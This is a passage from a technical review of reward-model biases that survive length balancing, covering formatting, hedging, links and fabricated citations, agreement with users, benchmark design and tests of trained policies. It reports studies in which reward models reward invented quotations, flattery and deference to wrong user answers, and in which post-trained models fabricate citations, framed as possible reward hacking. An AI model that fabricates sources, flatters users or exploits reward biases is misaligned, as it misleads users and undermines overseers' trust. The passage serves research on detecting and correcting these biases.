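| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

Most of the rise in the list win rate had happened at 0.14% of added data, at most about 100 pairs. The win rate for bold text needed more pairs to rise, then passed the rate for lists.

The added pairs had more influence than the percentages suggest. After the deletions, no other pair contained a list, so nothing contradicted the new ones. Each added pair was also a matched pair, so only the list could explain its label. In ordinary data, where lists appear in both chosen and rejected responses, 100 such pairs would probably have less effect.

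The experiment still matters for length balancing because pairs of nearly equal length lose little or no weight when a developer balances on length. If one response in such a pair has a list and usually wins, even a small number of these pairs could sustain a preference for lists. The developer can check for this by counting how often the response with the list wins in these pairs.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting every sample with a pattern did not fully remove the bias. Their evidence is the 57.5% win rate for bold text in the first row, since the 51% for lists is indistinguishable from no preference. With 200 pairs, 57.5% is only about two standard errors above 50%. When they again deleted the pairs containing either pattern in a later experiment, the win rates were 49% for bold and 52.5% for lists. The remaining preference for bold text may therefore have been noise or a difference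 between training runs.

If it was real, it may have come from the base model. Llama 3 8B already used bold text and lists heavily in its own answers, and a reward model built from it could associate them with better answers before training on any preference pairs. Deleting or balancing pairs wouldn't directly change that association.

In the later experiment, deletion removed 57% of the pairs and also lowered accuracy. On the benchmark RewardBench, the reward model trained on the remaining pairs scored 92.2% on ordinary chat and 75.5% on safety, compared with 98.3% and 83.1% for a model trained on all the pairs, even though the researchers had excluded test pairs that formatting might decide. The full-data model had win rates of 89% for bold text and 92.5% for lists, so deletion removed nearly all of a large bias. But the researchers did not train a control on a random 43% of the data, so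 the smaller dataset alone could explain the lost accuracy.

### Reward models that penalise correct long answers

Fein and colleagues looked for length bias using school mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. Llama then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words.

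The first two columns of figures show how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column gives the rank correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2. The numbers in the models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Correlation of length and score |
|---|---|---|---|
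| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. Its 83.7% accuracy when the correct solution was verbose reflects a preference for long text. The four newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was long, and AllenAI-Llama-8B did little better than chance in those cases.

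Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to discourage verbosity. This is plausible and fits the overcorrection that followed some of the balancing experiments. But they had no earlier versions of the newer models, from before the curation, for comparison. DeBERTa can't serve as that baseline because its base model and most of its training data differ from those of the other models.

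The rewriting may also have contributed to the penalty. Fein and colleagues prompted a small language model to add explanation and context while keeping the same answer, and it could have introduced mistakes in the 300 extra words. They describe checking the original solutions but not the expanded ones. They also did not include a control rewrite at the original length, so some of the penalty may be for the rewriter's style.

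Despite these penalties, length correlated positively with score for all five models on RewardBench 2, perhaps because longer responses there contained more useful content. A developer who saw only the correlation might conclude that AllenAI-Llama-8B still favoured length and correct it further, worsening its errors on long correct solutions. The mathematics results may not apply to other kinds of writing, since a model could penalise padding in a calculation but reward it in an essay.

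### Hedging and stated confidence

The same five reward models scored short answers with and without an expression of doubt. For a multiple-choice question with a known answer, a sensible ranking from best to worst would be the plain correct answer, the hedged correct answer, the hedged wrong answer and the plain wrong answer. Fein and colleagues found that hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in ranking it above a plain wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

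The penalty ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Skywork-Llama-8B, the most accurate of the five on RewardBench 2, lost 27.1 points. It preferred a hedged correct answer to an unhedged wrong one on only 26.5% of mathematics questions and 46.3% of questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. On PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with believable wrong options, it did so on 66.8% of questions.

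Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer direct answers only when they can recognise the correct one, which would make the preference reasonable. They separated the questions each model ranked correctly from those it got wrong. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time in the first group and 98.6% in the second, so its ability to answer the question made almost no difference.

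On PlausibleQA, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of the correct answer 84.6% of the time when its ranking was right, but only 23.5% when its ranking was wrong. It also preferred hedged wrong answers to plain wrong ones 62.6% of the time. On mathematics, it almost always preferred the plain version. Averaging across subjects would hide this difference, just as averaging across prompts hid differences in the reweighted reward model's results.

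The hedge's seven extra words explain at most part of the penalty. The four newer models penalised length in the mathematics test, but DeBERTa gave long solutions higher scores and still penalised hedged answers.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, avoided the length problem almost entirely by adding a line with a confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to the end of each response. They explained the scale in the prompt. They tested ArmoRM and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, which like Zephyr gives an implicit score. When two copies of a response differed only in the confidence score, both models consistently preferred the copy with the higher one, whether the response was originally chosen or rejected. The models also preferred many more of the rejected responses when the rejected response had the high score and the chosen one had the low score.

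A reward model that prefers high numbers may not prefer confident wording, because it might treat "9" as a rating of the response's quality. Fein and colleagues noticed that some models favoured particular numbers, so they used the words "low", "medium" and "high" instead. They measured whether each model preferred higher stated confidence on the questions it answered correctly. The rank correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and almost zero for DeBERTa, so even the best of the five models linked confidence to correctness only weakly.

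Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain few explicit confidence scores. The reward models probably generalised from something else, such as confident wording or what their base models had learned about high ratings. In that case, a developer who counted confidence scores in the training pairs would find almost nothing to balance, even though the reward model would respond strongly to them.

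To remedy this, they created the missing examples and fine-tuned an existing reward model on them. The new pairs favoured high confidence for chosen responses and low confidence for rejected ones. Before fine-tuning, the model scored high confidence above low confidence even for rejected responses. Afterwards it scored low confidence higher for those responses, and its rankings of the original responses hardly changed. This compares a reward model before and after training data were added, but the data targeted confidence rather than length.

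Human labels can also favor a confident tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment that varied the assertiveness and complexity of outputs. People preferred the more assertive outputs, and assertiveness also distorted their judgments of whether an output contained errors. Asking annotators to mark factual mistakes therefore does not fully remove this bias. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factuality and inconsistency.

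These results help explain why a policy's stated confidence rose in the length-penalty experiment. Lamparth and colleagues used Skywork-Llama-8B as the fixed reward model, and Fein and colleagues' tests show that it already favoured direct answers over hedged ones, a preference the policy could exploit.

### Links, references and invented sources

Evidence on citations comes from ratings by people, AI judges and reward models. Most of it concerns links, which are easier to count than references in ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues measured how often links appeared in preferred and rejected responses in several datasets.

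| Collection | Who judged | Preferred responses with a link | Other responses with a link | Extra length of preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 1.20% | 1.08% | 20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 1.58% | 1.32% | 36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 3.17% | 2.32% | 13% |

They conclude that GPT-4 favours links and people don't. The difference among human votes is about 60 responses in nearly 50,000 pairs, which could be due to chance. In AlpacaEval, a collection of responses to 805 test prompts, the preferred responses were also much longer, and longer responses have more room for links. UltraFeedback was the only dataset where links increased by a larger proportion than length.

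The matched pairs give stronger evidence about GPT-4 because most of the response is the same in both versions. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the link 87.25% of the time. Human annotators did not judge these pairs, so there is no equally controlled figure for people.

Reward models that score each response separately differed on links. FsfairX and OffsetBias favoured the version with the link in 64.5% and 62% of pairs, while ArmoRM favoured the version without it in 73%. Removing a web address also removes many tokens, so a length preference could have affected all three results. We therefore can't safely predict from these models whether a model trained on length-balanced data will favour links.

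A link is also weak evidence that a source exists or supports the claim. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the prompt is a request for newspaper sentences containing the phrase "There are great options". The preferred response gives two quotations and attributes them to the *Guardian* and *Forbes*, without dates or URLs. The other response is a refusal to provide verbatim excerpts. They present this as an example of a format preference and don't report whether the quotations are real.

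In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a preference model on only the surface features of citations, to test what an evaluator would favour if it could not see whether the cited works existed. The model preferred the output of post-trained language models 86% of the time (post-training turns a text-predicting model into an assistant). By holding the number of citations fixed, he found that the preference came from their quantity.

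After post-training, the rate at which the same models invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. An evaluator that counts sources would therefore tend to favour the models that fabricate more. But Naboulsi built this preference model for the study, and it had no access to the rest of the response. A reward model used in practice takes the whole response as input and might recognise some well-known works or implausible titles, so his result shows only what a reward model could learn from counting citations.

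Naboulsi also compared a request for citations with a request for a longer answer of matched length. In post-trained models, asking for citations increased fabrication by 28.4 points more than asking for length in his corrected analysis, and by 12.6 points more in his preregistered analysis, so answer length alone does not explain the fabrication. He concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because ordinary instruction-following could explain the results and he never changed a reward during training.

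None of these experiments tested whether a reward model scores a real reference above an invented one. A developer could test this by scoring three versions of a response: one with a genuine reference, one with an invented reference in the same format, and one with a neutral sentence of equal length. The score difference between the first two would measure sensitivity to whether the source exists, and the difference between the last two would measure how much the model rewards the appearance of a source.

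### Agreement with the user

A reward model can favour agreement by preferring a flattering tone or by preferring the answer the user suggested. These preferences need separate tests, and the published results for them differ.

Fein and colleagues tested whether a user's suggested answer changes how a reward model scores the options. They selected questions on which the model scored the correct option highest, added a sentence to each question with the user's proposed answer, and scored the options again. The table shows how often the model then scored the user's answer highest.

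| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Each model had already ranked the answers to these questions correctly, so the first column should ideally be 0% and the second 100%. The rates also varied by subject. A wrong suggestion reversed Skywork-Llama-8B's correct ranking on 51% of mathematics questions but only 11.7% of PlausibleQA questions.

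Some of the failures may reflect unstable rankings rather than deference to the user. A weak reward model gets some questions right by luck, and almost any change to the prompt could then alter its ranking. DeBERTa ranked the user's suggested answer higher about equally often whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that the model had little ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Replacing the suggestion with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show how often rankings change without a suggestion.

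Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from inside the model. They averaged its final internal representation, a long list of numbers, separately for answers that agreed with the user and answers that disagreed. The difference between the two averages gave a direction associated with agreement. They subtracted each response's component along that direction before the model scored it. The same kind of correction worked fairly well for length and hedging.

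For agreement, the correction usually reduced helpful deference as well as harmful deference. On BigBench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B gave way to wrong suggestions 36.5% of the time before the correction and 16% after it. On questions the model had originally got wrong, a correct suggestion from the user led it to the right answer 57% of the time before the correction and 16.8% after it.

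A bonus for agreeing with the user can cause errors or correct them, and the two effects are hard to separate. Suppose a reward model scores the right answer 0.5 points above the wrong one on one question and 0.5 points below it on another. If the user suggests the wrong answer to the first question and the right answer to the second, an agreement bonus of 0.8 points puts the suggested answer ahead both times, which causes an error on the first question and corrects one on the second. Cutting the bonus to 0.3 prevents the first error but leaves the second uncorrected. To prevent the error and keep the correction, the bonus would have to depend on how likely the user is to be right.

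On mathematics questions, the correction made AllenAI-Llama-8B accept wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and helpful ones less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%). A smaller bonus for agreement doesn't explain both changes. Subtracting the direction probably also removed information that the model used to judge the answers. Fein and colleagues therefore class agreement as a complex bias that a single direction can't capture.

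Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a flattering tone. They asked questions that contained opinions, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and one version of each response validated the user's view more. People preferred that version about half the time, and the reward models preferred it less often than people did. The AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time.

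Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap for openings such as "Sure, here are five countries". GPT-4 Turbo preferred responses with such an opening 88.75% of the time, compared with 59.5% for FsfairX, 30.5% for OffsetBias and 28.5% for ArmoRM. A developer who uses an AI judge to label new pairs while balancing on length could therefore add a preference for a pleasing tone that the original data lacked.

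The two kinds of agreement also relate to length differently. Fein and colleagues' competing answers use the same short template, so length has little effect on the comparison. Validation usually adds words, as in "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", and a reward model that penalises length may give flattery a lower score for that reason alone. Yet the r/AITA responses that took the user's side tended to be shorter. A low score for flattering phrases therefore does not guarantee that a length-balanced reward model will avoid rewarding agreement with a user who is wrong.

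## Held-out tests on fixed comparisons

Each surface feature needs its own set of matched pairs. A developer who has balanced the data on length can check more features by also using the reward model to score a fixed collection of responses held out from training. Some collections contain responses that researchers prepared in several styles, and others contain ordinary responses whose features a script can count. These responses differ in several ways at once, so the results are harder to interpret than results from matched pairs.

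### How RM-Bench varies style

RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which Wang and colleagues used to judge their reweighted models, tests whether a reward model prefers right answers to wrong ones when their styles differ. In an example from the paper, one reward model gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

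The benchmark has 1,327 prompts: 129 for chat, 441 for safety, 529 for mathematics and 228 for code. Each has a right and a wrong response, and GPT-4o usually wrote both. For harmful requests, an uncensored version of Llama wrote the wrong responses, so a reward model could also succeed on these by recognising Llama's style.

The original responses are detailed and use Markdown. GPT-4o removed the Markdown from each to make a plain-text version, then summarised that to make a concise version. Pairing each of the three versions of the right response with each of the three versions of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

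| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right, detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy are each the average of three cells. The overall figures weight the four subject areas equally, so the 129 chat prompts count as much as the 529 mathematics prompts. A chat accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of 5 to 9 points, depending on how often the three comparisons for a prompt have the same result.

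### Why the gap is more informative than the average

The best model in the RM-Bench paper, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy comparisons, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, for an average of 70.1%. A model with no style preference could get the same average by scoring 70.1% on all three. A bonus for elaborate style raises Easy accuracy and lowers Hard accuracy, so its effects largely cancel out in the average but remain visible in the gap between Easy and Hard, which was 42.4 points for this model.

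Wang and colleagues' main reweighting method cut the gap from 45.2 points to 17.0, while average accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 66.4%. Their length-only reweighting produced a negative gap, which means the model did better when the right answer was the plainer one.

But the gap also depends on how well the model judges content. Suppose the right answer's lead from content is normally distributed across pairs, with a standard deviation of one point, and the more elaborate style adds half a point. If the average lead is zero, Easy accuracy is 69% and Hard accuracy is 31%, a gap of 38 points. If the average lead is two points, the same style bonus gives 99% and 93%, a gap of 6 points.

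Wang and colleagues' original model had a larger gap where it judged content less accurately. On harmful requests, it was right 98.6% of the time when the styles matched, and the gap was 2.2 points. On code, it was right only 52.2% of the time when the styles matched, and the gap was 43.9 points. If balancing makes a model worse at judging content, the gap can therefore widen even if the model's preference for style doesn't increase, so Normal accuracy belongs in the same table as the gap.

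Two opposite biases can also produce a gap of zero. Suppose that after length balancing, the reward model subtracts 0.3 points for extra detail and adds 0.3 for Markdown. In the Easy comparisons, the right answer then loses 0.3 points if it is detailed plain text and the wrong one is concise, and gains 0.3 if it has Markdown and the wrong one is detailed plain text. If the right answer has Markdown and the wrong one is concise, the two effects cancel. The Hard comparisons reverse these effects, so Easy and Hard accuracy are about equal, and the biases are visible only in the nine separate cells.

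Even single cells don't completely isolate one feature. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove the Markdown without changing the content, but the right responses to safety prompts shrank from an average of 385 tokens to 172, which is too large a drop to come from deleting formatting symbols alone. The code responses shrank only from 664 tokens to 628, so they test formatting more cleanly. Normal comparisons aren't perfectly matched on length either. In chat, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed right ones 351, so a penalty on length would raise accuracy.

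Newer models do better on RM-Bench. Wang and colleagues describe the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, trained on 26 million curated pairs, as state of the art in robustness to length and formatting on the benchmark. Yet three of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested were from this series, and they still penalised long correct solutions and hedged answers. RM-Bench varies only detail and Markdown, so it would not reveal a growing preference for confident wording, citations or agreement.

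### What RewardBench 2 adds

In most of RewardBench 2, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four. It makes an error if any wrong answer scores higher than the good one, which is closer to how best-of-N selection fails. The benchmark's Ties section contains prompts with several correct answers. Lamparth and colleagues note that results on this section depend on the size of score differences, whereas ordinary accuracy depends only on which response ranks first. A large score difference between two equally correct answers suggests that the reward model is responding to something other than correctness.

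A developer who tunes the strength of length balancing on one benchmark should keep another untouched until tuning is finished, to check whether the gains carry over. Wang and colleagues computed their training weights from RM-Bench losses, so RM-Bench was not a held-out test for them. A more detailed version of their method, with separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and the two kinds of safety prompt, raised average RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points and Hard accuracy by 10.2, but lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.3. The simpler version lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 1.4 points. They acknowledge that RewardBench 2 was not fully held out either, because they had consulted it when choosing their settings.

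However, RewardBench 2 does not vary style systematically, and accuracy on it can stay almost the same when bias changes a lot. When Fein and colleagues removed a direction associated with length from five reward models, mean accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, but the rank correlation between length and score for DeBERTa fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

### Regressing the score on several features

To find out which features a reward model responds to in ordinary text, the developer can collect a few hundred prompts with, say, eight responses each, count the features in every response and fit

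r(x, y) = a(x) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y) + error.

Here φ₁ to φ_K are the features, such as length in hundreds of words or the presence of a list, and w₁ to w_K are their weights. Each prompt has its own intercept a(x) because Bradley-Terry training leaves the overall level of each prompt's scores undetermined. The developer subtracts each prompt's average from the scores and the features, then runs an ordinary regression on what is left. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's reliance on features as the weights in this kind of regression, and also give a version that ignores constants added to all of a prompt's scores.

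A correlation with length alone can miss large weights. Suppose a balanced reward model subtracts 0.3 points for 100 extra words and adds 0.6 for a list, and a prompt has these eight responses of equal quality:

| Response | Number of responses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words, plain | 3 | 0 |
| 100 words, with a list | 1 | 0.6 |
| 200 words, plain | 1 | −0.3 |
| 200 words, with a list | 3 | 0.3 |

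The four short responses and the four long ones have the same average score, 0.15. The correlation between length and score is therefore zero, although the model penalises length and favours lists. A regression on both features recovers their weights, −0.3 for length and 0.6 for lists. In a regression on length alone, the slope equals the length weight plus the list weight times the rate at which lists become more common with length. Here, an extra 100 words raises the share of responses with lists by 0.5, so the slope is −0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.

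The regression can separate the two features only because one short response has a list and one long response doesn't. With two features, the standard error of each weight is proportional to 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the features among responses to the same prompt. At the 0.5 in this example, the standard errors are 15% larger than with no correlation. At 0.95, they are more than three times as large. When the estimated list weight is too high, the estimated length weight is usually too low, so the regression estimates the combined effect of a long response with a list much more precisely than the effect of either feature alone.

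Dropping one of the correlated features reduces the standard errors, but the remaining feature takes on part of the dropped feature's weight. It is better to collect more short responses with lists and more long ones without them. The developer can also compare only responses of similar length, as Wang and colleagues did to show that their training weights tracked length rather than lists. The weights' correlation with extra bullet points in the chosen response was −0.073 across all pairs, but 0.005 among pairs whose responses differed by fewer than 30 words.

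Unmeasured features cause the same problem. If longer responses are also more thorough, the estimated effect of length in a regression that omits thoroughness will include some of the effect of thoroughness. For mathematics or factual questions, including a variable for whether the answer is correct removes part of this problem. Separate terms for several length ranges would capture the nonlinear relation that Zhao and colleagues found.

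After balancing, the most useful comparison is between the weights for the original, random-subset and balanced models on the same responses, but published studies rarely report it. As a related check for their length-penalty experiment, Lamparth and colleagues suggest regressing the reward model's scores on stated confidence, within prompts and with length held constant. They expected a positive weight but did not run the regression. They also prove that no test on fixed responses can certify that a correction will work once a policy is trained on it.

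### Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

Researchers often report the correlation between length and score pooled across all prompts. This pooled figure mixes the reward model's treatment of length with differences between prompts. Suppose one prompt draws two short answers with low scores and another draws two long answers with high scores. In this invented example, a length correction fitted to all four answers subtracts 0.42 points per 100 words.

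| Prompt | Words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.0 | −0.21 |
| A | 150 | 0.1 | −0.53 |
| B | 250 | 1.0 | −0.05 |
| B | 350 | 1.1 | −0.37 |

The correction brings the pooled correlation to zero. But within each prompt, 100 extra words originally raised the score by only 0.1 points and now lower it by 0.32, so a mild bias toward longer responses has become a stronger bias toward shorter ones.

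Best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt. Before the correction, it would choose the longer answer to each prompt, and afterwards the shorter one. Reinforcement learning behaves similarly, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change which policy is best.

Balancing preference pairs on length avoids this mistake because it compares the lengths of responses to the same prompt. A developer could still misjudge the balanced model by testing it with a pooled correlation, which can differ widely from the average correlation within prompts. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the pooled rank correlation between length and score was 0.37 on RewardBench 2, while the average correlation within prompts was −0.06 on a different set of prompts, from AlpacaEval.

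### Two length corrections on five reward models

Lamparth et al. and Fein et al. report the same test of two corrections that leave the training data unchanged. The first, a calibration proposed by Huang et al. in 2025, fits a smooth curve to scores against length across all prompts and subtracts that curve from the scores. The second removes a direction from the reward model's internal representation. To find that direction for AlpacaEval, Fein et al. sampled 64 responses to each of 293 prompts and compared the two longest with the two shortest.

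The researchers then had Llama 3.2 1B write 64 candidates for each of 512 other prompts, and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring one. The calibration cut the average absolute pooled correlation across the five models from 0.316 to 0.037, but the within-prompt average rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Removing the direction lowered the within-prompt average to 0.035.

The next table shows how often the answers selected after each correction win against those selected before it. The win rates include AlpacaEval's statistical adjustment for length, and 50% means no change in quality.

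| Reward model | Original correlation | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
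| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The average rose only slightly, but individual models changed more. The calibration worked for DeBERTa, the model with the strongest original length bias. It reversed the sign of the correlation with length for all three Skywork models and strengthened AllenAI-Llama-8B's existing preference for short answers. The average absolute correlation for these four newer models rose from 0.087 to 0.133.

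A smaller correlation did not always mean better answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation came closest to zero when the researchers removed the direction, but its selected answers won only 46.2% of comparisons, the worst result in the table. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest preference for short answers after calibration, yet its win rate rose slightly. Lamparth and colleagues caution that the length-adjusted win rate can change when the selected answers change length.

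The researchers could check the selected answers directly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted the corrections on 512 questions and tested them on another 807, again with 64 candidates each.

| Reward model | Original correlation | After calibration | After removing the direction | Original accuracy | Accuracy, calibration | Accuracy, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
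| DeBERTa | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Here the calibration gave all four newer models a preference for longer answers, the opposite of its effect on AlpacaEval. Differences between prompts could explain both results. Answers to open-ended prompts that call for length may also score higher, which would make the fitted curve too steep, so subtracting it would penalise length within a prompt. Hard mathematics problems may draw long solutions that are usually wrong, which would make the curve slope down, so subtracting it would reward length. Neither paper tests this explanation.

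Mean accuracy was 62.1% before correction, 61.2% after calibration and 62.8% after removing the direction. Most of the loss from calibration comes from AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose accuracy fell by 3.6 points, and almost all of the gain from removing the direction comes from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose by 3.6 points. The changes for the remaining models are too small to matter much. Calibration did not change Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy, although the model's correlation with length rose fivefold.

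The developers of the better-performing method ran the comparison. The two papers share several authors, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The researchers also tested the calibration at only one strength, and a weaker version might have overcorrected less. Whichever method is better, the most important result for testing a balanced model is that a correction can almost eliminate the pooled correlation and still leave most reward models with a stronger length preference where selection takes place.

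### Searching for features nobody listed

RM-Bench and the regression measure only features that someone chose in advance. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's automated search looks for others using only the reward model's scores. As Lamparth and colleagues summarise it, the method rewrites responses to change a candidate attribute while keeping their length the same. The reward model and a strong language model acting as judge then evaluate both versions. An attribute counts as a bias if the reward model scores responses with it higher but the judge rates them worse.

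The researchers applied this to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, called Skywork-Llama-8B in the tables above, using invented prompts on five topics. Of 17 candidate attributes, 10 met the criterion at the 1% level after correction for multiple tests. The reward model gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words, an invented quotation attributed to a named official, or made-up supporting details. The rewrites preserved length, so length can't explain these preferences, and this kind of bias could survive length balancing. However, the audit covered one finished model and didn't compare versions from before and after a change in its training data.

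The search was designed to find attributes that the reward model might wrongly favour, so the figure of 10 out of 17 doesn't mean that most surface features are biases. A fair estimate for any one attribute requires testing it on new prompts. The rewriting may also have introduced other changes, which a placebo paraphrase would help to measure.

The audit will not report an attribute that both the judge and the reward model favour, however harmful it is. This is a serious gap for features such as links and validation of the user's views, which AI judges favoured strongly in the matched-pair tests. The method could also produce false alarms, for example if the judge penalises informal wording that users prefer. Few people would defend triple spaces or invented quotations, so the judge is probably right about those. For less clear attributes, people with relevant knowledge should compare the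 same rewrites. A second judge from another developer would help only if it doesn't share the first one's preferences.

A search can also start from comparisons the reward model has already scored. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for the scores that the reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave to 50 response pairs. It then filtered these explanations with counterfactual responses and combined similar ones, which left six candidate mechanisms. A sample of 50 pairs is more likely to reveal common biases than rare ones. A feature that appears in 2% of pairs has a 36% chance of being absent from the sample.

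Both searches generate hypotheses about one model, and matched pairs can then test whether length balancing strengthened the preferences the searches find. Searching only the original model could miss a bias that appeared after balancing, so the search should cover the balanced model too.

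## Testing what a policy does with the remaining sensitivity

A reward model can do well on fixed comparisons and still train a policy badly, because those comparisons contain only existing responses, while a policy in training keeps moving towards whatever scores highest. A developer who has balanced the data on length therefore also needs to optimise a policy against the new reward model and examine the policy's answers.

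### How optimisation magnifies a small bonus

Suppose the balanced reward model still adds 0.3 points for a list. An answer with a list then has a predicted 57% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer without one. Suppose also that 10% of the starting policy's answers contain a list, that lists are unrelated to quality, and that the rest of the score has a standard deviation of one point. Best-of-4 selection raises the share of answers with a list to about 13%, and best-of-64 raises it to about 18%.

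Reinforcement learning can raise the share of lists much further. For the policy that maximizes the usual objective, the 0.3 bonus multiplies the odds of a list by exp(0.3/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If β is 0.1, the odds rise twentyfold and the share of lists rises from 10% to 69%. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but longer runs and weaker penalties bring the policy closer to it.

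Only the ratio of the score to β matters here, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. The reward model's ranking accuracy stays the same, but the policy changes less during training. This can mislead a developer after balancing. If the balanced reward model has learned less and gives most responses similar scores, its policy may use fewer lists only because training has changed it less.

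A correction can also spread the scores out. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' constructed examples, removing the length term raises the typical size of the scores by 26%, because length had partly cancelled out other features. They recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of responses before and after a correction. The developer can also rescale the scores so that their average spread within a prompt is the same for every reward model.

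### Comparing policies under the original and balanced rewards

The comparison needs a starting policy, a set of new prompts and three kinds of reward model: the original, the random-subset control and the balanced one. Best-of-N selection is the test that takes less compute. The policy generates, say, 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selects the response it scores highest from the same 64. Any difference between the selected responses then comes from the reward models.

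The developer then trains a separate copy of the policy on each reward, using the same prompts, number of steps and β, and repeats this with several seeds. This takes more compute, but best-of-64 selection would miss responses that the starting policy almost never writes and that training can make common.

A developer can also use the best-of-N candidates to estimate the result of reinforcement learning. The developer weights each candidate in proportion to exp(r/β), instead of keeping only the top one, and then averages quality and each feature using those weights. As the number of candidates grows, these averages approach those of the best policy under the usual objective. But they become unreliable when a few candidates get most of the weight. For example, if β is 0.1 and one candidate scores 0.5 points above 63 tied candidates, it gets 70% of the weight. The 64 candidates then provide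 about as much information as two equally weighted ones.

The measure of quality has to be independent of the reward, because a judge with the same preferences would count the exploited feature as an improvement. Questions with known answers are the safest choice. For other tasks, the developer can ask people who know the subject to compare the answers, without telling them which reward was used to train the policy behind each answer.

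Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with or giving way to the user) in the policy's answers, and also suggest tracking formatting and hedging. After length balancing, it makes sense to add refusals and citations, including whether the cited sources exist. Some features show up only on suitable prompts. A test for sycophancy, for example, needs prompts in which the user is wrong.

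They also recommend repeating the comparison with at least two starting policies from different model families, because the same correction can help one policy and harm another.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

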